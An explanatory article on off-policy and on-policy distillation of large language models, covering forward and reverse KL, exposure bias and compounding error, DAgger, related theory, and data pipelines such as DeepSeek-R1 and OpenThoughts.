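# Off-policy distillation of large language models, and how it differs from on-policy distillation

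## What off-policy distillation is and how it differs from on-policy distillation

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it mostly to move a large model's abilities into a smaller, cheaper one. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists two other uses: merging several specialist models into one, and teaching a model behaviour that at first requires extra context in its prompt.

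In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text it did not write, usually the teacher's. In on-policy distillation, the current student writes the text and the teacher scores it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which for a language model is the next piece of text.

### Tokens, prefixes and rollouts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<n}$, the model computes a number $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

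$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<n}) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, and higher values spread the probability more evenly. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. To write a response, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, repeating until the response ends. A complete response sampled this way is a rollout, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each token becomes part of every later prefix, so one early choice can change everything after it. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the finished response is the trajectory (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*).

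Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts $x$ and responses $y$, which come from people or from a model. It raises the probability of each response token given the tokens before it by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The single token that the response contains at each position is called a hard target, while a soft target is the teacher's whole distribution over the vocabulary at that position.

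In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own rollouts instead of copying example responses. An automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a software test, gives each rollout a reward $R(x,y)$, and training raises the average reward. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) point out in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* that this fails on problems far beyond the model's ability, because almost no rollout is correct and there is little to reinforce.

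### The general objective

One formula covers both kinds of distillation. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give a version equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_{|y|}}{|y|}\right], \qquad D_n = D\big(\pi_S^\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

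Here $\pi_S^\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The divergence $D$ measures how far apart the two models' next-token distributions are. The rollout policy $\rho$ is the source of the responses. The formula computes the divergence between student and teacher at each prefix, averages it over the prefixes in a response, and then averages over responses and prompts.

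Distillation is off-policy when $\rho = \pi_T$ and on-policy when $\rho = \pi_S^\theta$. The two can also be mixed. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced a parameter for the fraction of training responses that the student generates, and tested values of 0, 0.5 and 1. When the student generates responses, $\rho$ depends on the weights being trained, but implementations usually ignore this dependence and treat each sampled response as fixed text when computing the update.

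The choice of $\rho$ also changes what the teacher must supply. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two protocols. In the off-policy protocol, the teacher returns complete responses, while in the on-policy protocol it returns log-probabilities for tokens that the student chose. A commercial model that returns only text can therefore serve as an off-policy teacher, but it cannot supply the log-probabilities that this on-policy protocol needs.

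### Forward and reverse KL

For $D$, most work uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric and so comes in two directions. At a given prefix,

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_{v} \pi_T(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_{v} \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student assigns very low probability to tokens the teacher is fairly likely to produce. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens the teacher would almost never produce.

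An invented example shows the difference. The problem is 5 + 2 × 3, and the response so far reads "The first step is to". Suppose the teacher gives probability 0.95 to "multiply", 0.04 to "add" and 0.01 to a third word, while the student gives 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 1.35. Its largest term, 0.95 × log(0.95/0.20) = 1.48, belongs to "multiply", the word the student neglects. Reverse KL is 1.97, and its largest term, 0.75 × log(0.75/0.04) = 2.20, belongs to "add", the word the student wrongly prefers. (Negative terms for other words bring both totals down a little.)

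Forward KL usually goes with teacher text and reverse KL with student text. Piskorz and colleagues give two reasons for the habit, one of them algebraic. The forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses equals the sum of the token-level forward KLs, averaged over text that the teacher wrote:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_S(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T} \sum_{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

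Swapping the two models gives the corresponding identity for reverse KL and student text. The other reason is that many implementations save memory by estimating the divergence from one sampled token per position instead of computing it over the full vocabulary. This estimate is unbiased for forward KL if the token is drawn from the teacher, and for reverse KL if it is drawn from the student.

Neither reason shows that the usual pairs train better students. Who writes the text and how to compare the distributions are separate decisions, and anyone with access to both full distributions can use any comparison with either source of text. For example, the basic on-policy loss of Agarwal and colleagues applies forward KL to text that the student wrote, and they used that combination for summarisation and arithmetic in their main comparison.

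### One arithmetic problem under each method

In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, such as this solution to 5 + 2 × 3: "The first step is to multiply: 2 × 3 = 6. Then 5 + 6 = 11." The student produces a distribution over the next token after every prefix of this text. After "The first step is to", the hard target is "multiply". The student gave it a probability of 0.20, so the loss there is −log 0.20 = 1.61. With the teacher's probabilities as a soft target, the loss is 1.57, the sum of the forward KL (1.35) and the entropy of the teacher's distribution (0.22), which training the student cannot change. After "2 × 3 =", the student presumably already gives "6" a high probability, so the loss is close to zero. The update therefore comes mainly from the prediction of "multiply".

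However, no prefix in that solution contains a mistake, so a student that later begins with "5 + 2 = 7" has not been trained to continue from there, and its errors can compound.

On-policy distillation starts with the student's own attempt: "The first step is to add: 5 + 2 = 7. Then 7 × 3 = 21." (The wrong answer 21 also appears in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines that did much to popularise the method.) The teacher processes this text in a single pass, without generating any of its own, and returns the probability it assigns to each token. It gives "add" a probability of 0.04, against the student's 0.75, so the log-ratio is −2.93. An update that uses this number as a reward makes the student less likely to write "add" at that point. The final "21" draws almost no penalty, because the teacher also gives "21" a high probability after "7 × 3 =".

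Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real rollout. A small Qwen3 model answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model, heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but did not penalize the wrong final answer.

RLVR would start from the same student attempt, but the check would show only that 21 is wrong. Training would make the student less likely to write that response without identifying whether the mistake was in the order of operations or the multiplication. The table sorts the methods by who writes the text and how dense the feedback is, much as Thinking Machines does.

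| Method | Who writes the training text | Density of feedback | Feedback on 5 + 2 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher text | Teacher (off-policy) | Dense: a target for every token | Write "multiply" after "The first step is to", and so on to "11" |
| RLVR | Current student (on-policy) | Sparse: one reward per response | 21 is wrong |
| On-policy distillation | Current student (on-policy) | Dense: a teacher score for every token | Heavy penalty on "add", almost none on "21" |

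### Off-policy, offline and self-written text

"Off-policy" is easy to confuse with "offline". Zhao and colleagues explain that off-policy and on-policy describe where the training text comes from, while offline and online usually describe whether training uses a fixed dataset or keeps collecting new data. People probably treat the words as synonyms because a stored set of teacher responses is both off-policy and offline.

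*AllMem* (2026), a recipe for models that handle long inputs, has the student write its responses once, before distillation begins, and then trains on that fixed collection. This is called "offline on-policy distillation", a phrase that also appears in the title of *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026). Song and Zheng use a stricter definition, under which only text from the current student counts as on-policy, so the stored responses stop being on-policy as the student's weights change. Having the teacher score them again updates the scores, but the prefixes still come from the earlier student. The strict definition is safer for interpreting experiments, since what a student writes can change a lot during training.

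The terms "offline" and "online" can have different meanings in machine translation. According to *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in that field, "offline" can mean that the teacher produces its targets before training, and "online" that it produces them during training. A method that is online in this sense is still off-policy if it trains only on reference translations.

Off-policy text can also come from the same model that is being trained. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies self-distillation, in which the same weights serve as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt $x$ plus some extra context $f$, such as an instruction or a comment on the model's answer, while the student receives only $x$. In the off-policy version, the text comes from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f)$,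 and the student learns to match it without seeing $f$. This text is off-policy because it comes from a distribution other than the student's own $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, even though the weights are the same and the text may have been generated seconds earlier. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses "off-policy" in the same way to describe earlier work on context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a certain text were still in its prompt.

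Selecting which of a model's outputs to keep can also make the data off-policy. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues sampled up to 32 attempts per problem from a model and kept one verified solution for each problem it solved. They count these solutions as off-policy data, even though the model generated them.

### A short history

Distillation got its name and its soft targets from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators on compressing groups of models into one. They argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. For example, it may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a many times smaller chance of being a carrot. On images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 when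 it also learned to match the soft targets of a larger network, which made 67. An image classifier gives one answer per input, so it has no prefix. A translation model predicts each word from the words before it, so it matters who wrote those words. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, ran a trained teacher over the training sentences, kept the best translation that a search procedure found for each, and trained the student on those translations as if they were ordinary data. This is the same procedure as SFT on teacher text. Their best student ran 10 times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. It also beat an undistilled baseline by 4.2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when both models simply took the likeliest word at each step.

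In 2023 this procedure became a cheap way to build chatbots. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 demonstrations from an OpenAI model, which cost them less than $500. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) soon found, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, that such students picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy. The turn to on-policy distillation began the same year with MiniLLM and a method from Agarwal and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues borrowed from robotics and imitation learning the idea of asking an expert about situations the learner has reached by itself. Averaged over student sizes, their on-policy students gained 1.7 to 2.1 times as much over their starting point as students trained with older distillation methods, depending on the task. Alibaba's Qwen team and Thinking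 Machines later reported that on-policy distillation needed much less computation than RLVR, and by 2026 many researchers considered student-written text the better choice in general. Piskorz and colleagues then independently varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, on students of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that student-written text had no consistent advantage in accuracy on the trained task or in keeping earlier abilities, although it helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

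## Why teacher-written training text creates a mismatch, and how to measure it

A student trained on teacher-written text learns to continue the teacher's prefixes, but when it generates text it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. After a mistake, the student's prefix is less like the text it trained on, which can make further mistakes more likely.

The same problem appears in robotics. Recordings of a careful driver mostly show the car in the middle of the lane, so a driving model trained on them has few examples of how to steer back from the edge.

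### How errors can compound

Most of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's choice of action in each state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner on recordings of the expert. SFT on teacher text is behaviour cloning in which each prefix is a state and each next token is an action.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's average rate of disagreement with the expert, measured in states that the expert visits. The learner's total expected cost $J$ then satisfies

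$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \epsilon T^2$$

The reasoning is short. Until its first error, the learner follows the expert's path, so the chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate at that step. In the worst case, that step and all later ones go wrong, which adds a cost of at most $T - t + 1$. Summing over the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon T^2$$

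*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where the cost does grow this fast and gives the conditions for slower growth. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner handles the first few steps and the expert finishes the task, moving the handover one step later adds at most $u$, and only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. Over $T$ steps, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon'$, where $\epsilon'$ is the disagreement rate in states that the learner itself visits.

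If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows linearly with $T$. If one mistake ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the cost grows quadratically again. Even when the expert can recover, $\epsilon'$ must also be small. Training on teacher text lowers the error rate on the teacher's prefixes but guarantees little about the error rate on the student's. A teacher may be able to recover from starting 5 + 2 × 3 with "5 + 2 = 7", but the student cannot learn to do so from solutions that never contain that line.

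As an example, suppose a student makes an error on 0.1% of tokens and writes 1,000 tokens. The chance of no error at all is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If every token from the first error onwards is bad, the expected number of bad tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right) \approx 368$$

If the student recovers immediately, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths.

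| Response length | Chance of no error | Expected bad tokens, no recovery | Expected bad tokens, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9,001 | 10 |

When the length grows 10-fold, from 100 to 1,000 tokens, the damage without recovery grows 75-fold. From 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the damage grows about 24-fold. Beyond that, almost every response already contains an error, so the damage can only grow about as fast as the length.

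Ross and colleagues quote an earlier sequence-prediction example that falls between the extremes. Its formula fits a task in which each error reverses all later answers until another error switches them back. With the same error rate and 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 284 bad tokens.

Ordinary text probably contains both extremes. A wrong digit early in a calculation can make the final answer wrong, while an odd adjective usually does no harm to what follows. Often, no single token is correct, because a teacher that samples its text could have chosen several. Studies of language models therefore usually measure a divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions instead of an error rate.

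### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Record the expert and train the learner on the recordings.
2. Run the learner, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached.
3. Add these labelled states to the dataset, retrain on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

In DAgger's early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor learner reaches states that a better one will never visit. After the last round, the developer keeps the learner from whichever round did best on a validation test. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

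After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the learners has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single learner on all the states collected over $N$ rounds. The proof assumes a well-behaved loss and unlimited samples in each round. The bound improves because the training error now covers the states that the learner reaches in use. DAgger does not make mistakes easier to undo, so $u$ stays the same. If no available learner can do well in those states, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

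On-policy distillation uses an idea from DAgger, but DAgger keeps the states from every earlier round, so much of its dataset is off-policy under the strict definition.

### How much error builds up in language models

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured where a real language model falls between linear and quadratic growth. They tested the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the expert. Their measure of error was the forward KL from the expert's next-token distribution to the model's. Let $a$ be its average over prefixes from the expert, and $b$ its average over prefixes that the model wrote. Their measure of excess accumulated error is equivalent to

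$$\text{excess} = 100 \times \left(\frac{b}{a} - 1\right)\%$$

An excess error of zero means the model does no worse on its own prefixes than on the expert's. The model received 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and wrote up to a maximum length of 512 tokens. The excess was 61% when the model always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding) and 39% with ordinary sampling. The total error grew almost quadratically with length.

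This supports the shape of the theoretical curve, but the effect is far smaller than the worst case. An excess of 61% makes the total error 1.6 times what it would be without accumulation, while the quadratic bound allows it to be hundreds of times as large. The excess also depended on how tokens were chosen. With the same weights, it ranged from 25% for sampling at a temperature of 1.2 to 70% for beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most likely. Greedy decoding got stuck repeating one sentence. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the decoding method, and a different training method might not remove it.

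He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had earlier found a much smaller effect. They gave a model either a human-written prefix or one it had written itself, and compared the continuations. With human prefixes, automatic scores improved by about 1% or less, and human raters scored the continuations about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for consistency with the context. The gap did not clearly grow as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Shuffling the words of a human prefix made the next stretch of text worse, but the effect faded as the model wrote more.

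In another experiment, a small-scale example of off-policy distillation, they trained a 4-layer student on text sampled from a 16-layer teacher. The student was far weaker, with a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia text compared with the teacher's 24 (lower is better). Even so, the divergence between the two models was at most about 3% larger on the student's prefixes than on the teacher's. The ratio of these divergences is defined almost the same way as $b/a$, except that it is computed at one position at a time and uses different divergence measures.

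Both results may be right. He and colleagues mostly tested prefixes of up to 60 tokens, with similar results at 80 and 100, while Arora and colleagues let responses run to 512. He and colleagues also used bounded divergences. KL is unbounded, so a few prefixes where the model goes badly wrong can dominate the average. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are proxies and that a model that ignores its prefix would pass their test. Both teams studied open-ended writing by small models, so their numbers do not transfer directly to mathematical solutions thousands of tokens long, where one early mistake can determine the final answer.

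### When length stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that behaviour cloning can avoid the dependence on length if it uses the logarithmic loss, which is the loss used in ordinary SFT. The older bound takes the error rate per step as given, while the newer analysis works out how well the trained learner will perform from the number of expert responses, $n$.

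Their key step treats the response as a whole. Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in the same state. Until the first disagreement, the expert and the learner are on the same path. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is writing, and moving from training to use adds no penalty. If the total reward for a response lies between 0 and $R$, the learner loses at most $R$ times this chance. Training with the logarithmic loss makes the chance shrink as $n$ grows, so that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

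$$\text{expected reward lost} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent, which the proof assumes to be finite for simplicity. The length $T$ does not appear.

This is consistent with the worked example. A student with an error rate of 0.1% per token still has a 63% chance of making a mistake somewhere in 1,000 tokens. But longer responses also give the student more tokens to learn from, so under the theorem's conditions, training on the same number of responses produces a lower error rate per token.

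There are three conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert.
- The total reward must not grow with length. One mark for a correct final answer meets this condition. If every token earns its own mark, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly.
- The same parameters must serve every position, as they do in a transformer, and longer tasks must not need a more complex learner. Otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with length.

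Language-model teachers usually sample their responses, which weakens the guarantee. The bound on the loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses, so halving it takes about four times as many responses, compared with twice as many for a deterministic teacher. The bound still doesn't depend on response length if the total reward is bounded.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no online method can improve on this result for every class of learners, but they still expect online methods to help with particular problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a mistake there is easy to fix at the second step. DAgger can learn the fix from a few episodes, while an offline learner has to learn the first action.

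Their experiments gave mixed support. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow as tasks lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow with length in the one language test, where a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues explain this by the third condition, because they took the size of the expert's weights as a sign that longer sequences needed a more complex model. The explanation is plausible, but many reasoning problems also get harder as they get longer.

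Distillation probably breaks the first condition most often, because a small student usually cannot represent a much larger teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give distillation into a weaker student as an example, and prove that error can then depend on length again. They measure error as a squared distance between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole responses. Even if the best available student is close to the teacher, next-token training can produce one whose error is larger than the best student's by a factor proportional to $T$.

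The same limit applies to any objective that sums a separate loss for each token, including those used in online imitation learning. In the worst case, having the student write the text would therefore not solve the problem either. Rohatgi and colleagues show that another estimator avoids this limit in principle, but it is computationally impractical. These are all worst-case results, so they do not establish how large the problem is for any particular teacher and student.

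### When the student's text is unfamiliar to the teacher

Training on student-written text reduces exposure bias but creates a mismatch for the teacher, which must score continuations of prefixes it would rarely write. Its scores can then become unreliable. The arithmetic example showed a mild form of this problem, where the teacher gave "21" a high probability after "7 × 3 =" even though 21 is the wrong answer to the original problem.

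Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested how the teacher's advantage over the student changes as the student's text gets longer. They collected the student's math solutions that were longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher continue. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher.

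Unfamiliar prefixes are probably not the only reason for the drop. Solutions that long may come from unusually hard problems or failed attempts, and the teacher may have little chance of correcting them after 16,000 tokens. The test also measures whether the teacher can finish the solution, not whether its token scores are sound. Still, a training run with responses of up to 15,000 tokens also suggests that long prefixes cause problems. The student's next-token distributions first became unusually spread out at the ends of responses, and the problem then moved towards the beginning.

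The teacher's scores can still help distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. Li and colleagues averaged the log-ratio between teacher and student probabilities over each complete response. A randomly chosen correct response scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about three times in four. This was true even for a teacher that failed to improve the student, so scores can be informative about whole responses even when they are not very useful for training on individual tokens.

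Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, argue that training text should be close to what both the teacher and the student would write. They suggest that when the two models are poorly matched, the student's responses move further from the teacher's distribution as they get longer.

### What to measure before training

The cheapest check is the perplexity of teacher text under the student. For $N$ tokens of teacher responses, it is

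$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the student's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The calculation needs only text from the teacher, so it works when the teacher is a commercial model that returns no probabilities.

A student can have high perplexity on text sampled from the teacher even if it matches the teacher perfectly. The logarithm of that perplexity is on average the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, and the entropy is higher when the teacher's phrasing is more varied.

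Perplexity also uses only the teacher's prefixes, so it cannot show what happens after the student makes a mistake. In the GPT-2 experiment, Arora and colleagues found that log-perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on expert prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes. These correlations are across response lengths for one model, so they do not show how well perplexity would rank different students.

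Excess accumulated error measures how much larger the student's error is on its own prefixes than on the teacher's. To calculate it, a developer samples responses from both models and computes the forward KL between the models at every prefix. If the average is 0.10 on teacher text and 0.14 on student text, the excess is 40%. Repeating the calculation for different lengths shows whether errors build up as the text gets longer. The student should generate text with the decoding settings it will have in deployment, because these settings greatly changed the GPT-2 result.

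This measure requires the teacher's full probabilities and a vocabulary shared by both models. Because the measure is a ratio, a student that is equally bad on both kinds of prefix gets a low score. It also relies on the teacher being a good guide on student prefixes, which is doubtful for long responses.

The top-$k$ overlap ratio compares the tokens that each model considers likeliest. If $S_k(n)$ and $T_k(n)$ are the student's and the teacher's $k$ likeliest tokens at position $n$, the ratio over $N$ positions is

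$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|S_k(n)\cap T_k(n)|}{k}$$

For example, take $k = 4$ and the prefix "The first step is to". Suppose the student's four most likely next words are "add", "multiply", "find" and "solve", and the teacher's are "multiply", "add", "evaluate" and "compute". The two lists share two words, so the overlap at this position is 0.5. If the next two positions have overlaps of 0.75 and 1, the ratio for all three is the average, 0.75.

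Zhao and colleagues measured the ratio on the student's responses before training, with $k = 64$. It ranged from 57% to 89% across 17 teacher–student pairs and helped predict which pairs benefited from fresh student text. Ratios measured with different values of $k$ are not directly comparable.

The ratio's main weakness is that it ignores how much probability each token has. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "multiply" 0.95 and "add" 0.04, while the student gave them 0.20 and 0.75. With $k = 2$ the overlap is 100%, even though the student gives the wrong word a higher probability. A low ratio can also mislead, because a large $k$ includes many tokens that neither model is likely to write. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, prompts used in the teacher's own training produced a lower overlap but better accuracy, and the student put more of its probability on the shared tokens.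 The total probability of the shared tokens is therefore worth recording alongside the ratio.

Overlap also does not measure whether the student can learn anything new from the teacher. Li and colleagues found that larger teachers from the student's training pipeline brought only limited gains, while teachers with additional reinforcement learning brought much larger gains, even though their reasoning was still broadly similar to the student's.

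## Choosing the teacher and building the training set

Most off-policy distillation of language models is SFT on responses that a developer has sampled from a teacher, cleaned and stored. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) gives the general form. For each prompt $x$, the developer draws $K$ responses from the teacher, and a processing step $\Phi$ turns them into training examples:

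$$\mathcal{D} = \big\{\big(x,\; \Phi(x, \{y_1, \dots, y_K\})\big)\big\}, \qquad y_j \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)$$

The student then minimises the ordinary SFT loss on $\mathcal{D}$. In practice the work looks like this:

1. Collect prompts from competitions, forums, textbooks or existing datasets, or have a model write them.
2. Remove duplicate prompts and prompts that overlap with the tests. This is cheapest before the teacher has written anything.
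3. Sample one or more responses to each prompt.
4. Discard responses that are wrong, unfinished, repetitive or badly formatted.
5. Convert the rest to the student's chat format and train, counting the loss only on response tokens.

### What access to the teacher permits

A developer with black-box access to the teacher can send it prompts and read its replies. White-box access means having the weights, so the developer can also compute any probability the teacher assigns.

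SFT needs only the teacher's text, but soft targets and standard on-policy distillation need the teacher's probabilities. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate level of access. Many commercial services return the probability of each token their model generated, but usually not the probability of text from another model, such as the student.

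| What the teacher supplies | Off-policy options | Standard on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | SFT | No |
| Text and the probabilities of its own tokens | SFT, with responses chosen partly by teacher probability | No |
| Weights | SFT or soft targets | Yes |

Developers who can only query a closed model are largely confined to off-policy training, because they can't get a score for every token the student writes. They could still ask the closed model to grade or correct the student's writing in words. Their students may not inherit the closed model's safeguards. Some people use the word "distillation" only for the white-box kind, which is why Quanta Magazine wrote that distillation requires access to the teacher's internals.

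Some commercial models hide their reasoning, so even the text they return may be incomplete. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and asked for a short summary of the steps between them. The student can imitate these summaries, but they explain a known answer and may differ from the reasoning that would have found it.

A developer with white-box access can also take the responses from one source and the soft targets from another. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), for example, took responses from a public dataset and soft targets from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

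### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

Many open projects copied the recipe that DeepSeek-AI (2025) published in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters and learned, largely through RLVR, to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek then trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 804,745 samples using SFT alone.

About 600,000 of the samples contain reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code. DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones. It checked some responses with fixed rules and others by having an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them with a reference answer. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. The remaining 200,000 or so samples cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and some are reused from V3's training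 data.

DeepSeek had built this collection to train R1, so the reasoning came from an intermediate version of R1, not the finished model. The samples average 5,355 tokens and total 4.3 billion, and each student trained on the full set two or three times.

To keep test questions out of the training data, DeepSeek took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023 and removed text that shared ten consecutive units of text (a 10-gram) with a test question or solution. The company acknowledges that a paraphrased question would pass this check.

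DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher. It ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the result with the student distilled from the same base model.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
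| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The gap is large, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek reports that creating the SFT data took 5,000 GPU-hours, while training R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero took 142,000. Once R1 existed, distillation was the better way to improve this 32-billion-parameter model, but it could not have produced R1 itself. The student also still scored below R1's 79.8 on AIME 2024.

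### What the OpenThoughts experiments found

DeepSeek did not report how much each step of its data pipeline contributed. Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on that question, reported in *OpenThoughts* (June 2025). For each option at each step, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They usually carried the best-scoring option forward to the next step. R1 was the teacher until the last step, which compared teachers.

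| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of code questions | Best 2 sources: 41.3 | Best 16 sources: 36.4 |
| Answers per science question, same total | 1 answer: 35.5 | 16 answers: 35.7 |
| Choosing among mathematics answers | At random: 41.6 | Verified by a GPT model: 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | DeepSeek-R1: 41.6 | QwQ-32B: 44.2 |

The standard errors are around half a point, so the second row is a tie. A developer who runs out of good questions can therefore sample more answers to the ones already collected.

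The choice of question source changed code scores by up to 17 points. Within a source, keeping the questions that a language model rated hardest, or those to which it wrote the longest responses, beat random selection by about 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code.

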